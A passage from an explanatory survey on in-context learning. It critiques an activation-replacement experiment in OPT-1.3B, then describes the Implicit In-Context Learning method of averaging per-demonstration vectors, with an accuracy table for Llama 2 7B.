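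Kim's experiments don't establish the paper's conclusion that the two mechanisms are separable. Replacing the whole residual stream transfers the schema too, because the stream includes everything that earlier MLPs have written. In OPT-1.3B, Kim made this replacement at layer 22 of 24, where the state at the end may already contain the answer, "basketball". The two success rates also measure different things, since one adds up the probability of many suitable words and the other requires one exact word. Separating the mechanisms would require one intervention that changes only the pair and another that changes only the type, with each scored on both outcomes.

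The distinction still helps describe what a task vector can hold. Naming a capital requires only a type and a relation that the model has already learned. Naming Tim's sport requires a specific pair from the prompt. The film prompt falls in between, because its pairing is new but applies to a whole class of texts.

### Averaging one vector per demonstration

*Implicit In-Context Learning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a practical method that uses averaging for ordinary classification. The method runs the model on each demonstration separately and saves the attention and MLP outputs at the demonstration's last token in every layer. It averages these outputs over the demonstrations and mixes the averages into the model's states while the model processes the query. The order of the demonstrations makes no difference because they never attend to one another.

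Four coefficients per layer control the mixing. Li and colleagues need to train them only once per task, on the same demonstrations, which takes one to two minutes on one graphics processor. The table shows average accuracy in Llama 2 7B on nine datasets, usually with five demonstrations per class. The counts of stored numbers are based on 32 layers and states of 4,096 dimensions.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Stored numbers |
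|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 58.1 | 0 |
| Task vector | 66.2 | 4,096 |
| Saved label and formatting states | 68.3 | 262,144 per saved token |
| Averaged demonstration vectors | 75.1 | 262,144 |
| Full demonstrations | 76.4 | 262,144 per token |

Across nine datasets, the averaged vectors' mean score is within 1.3 points of the full prompt's, and the model runs as fast as it does without demonstrations. The gap is this small partly because of Subj, a dataset that asks whether a sentence is subjective, on which the full prompt reached only 52.6% and the averaged vectors 73.8%. On the other eight datasets, the full prompt leads by about 4 points on average.

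The training probably accounts for some of the success, since it adjusts 128 numbers using the correct labels, and re-weighting anchors in GPT2-XL showed how much a few trained numbers can help. The labels also have ordinary meanings, and the model already scored 83% on film reviews without demonstrations, so the average mainly has to show which labels to use and which property of the text matters. If the labels were foo and bar, it would also have to preserve which label goes with which kind of text.
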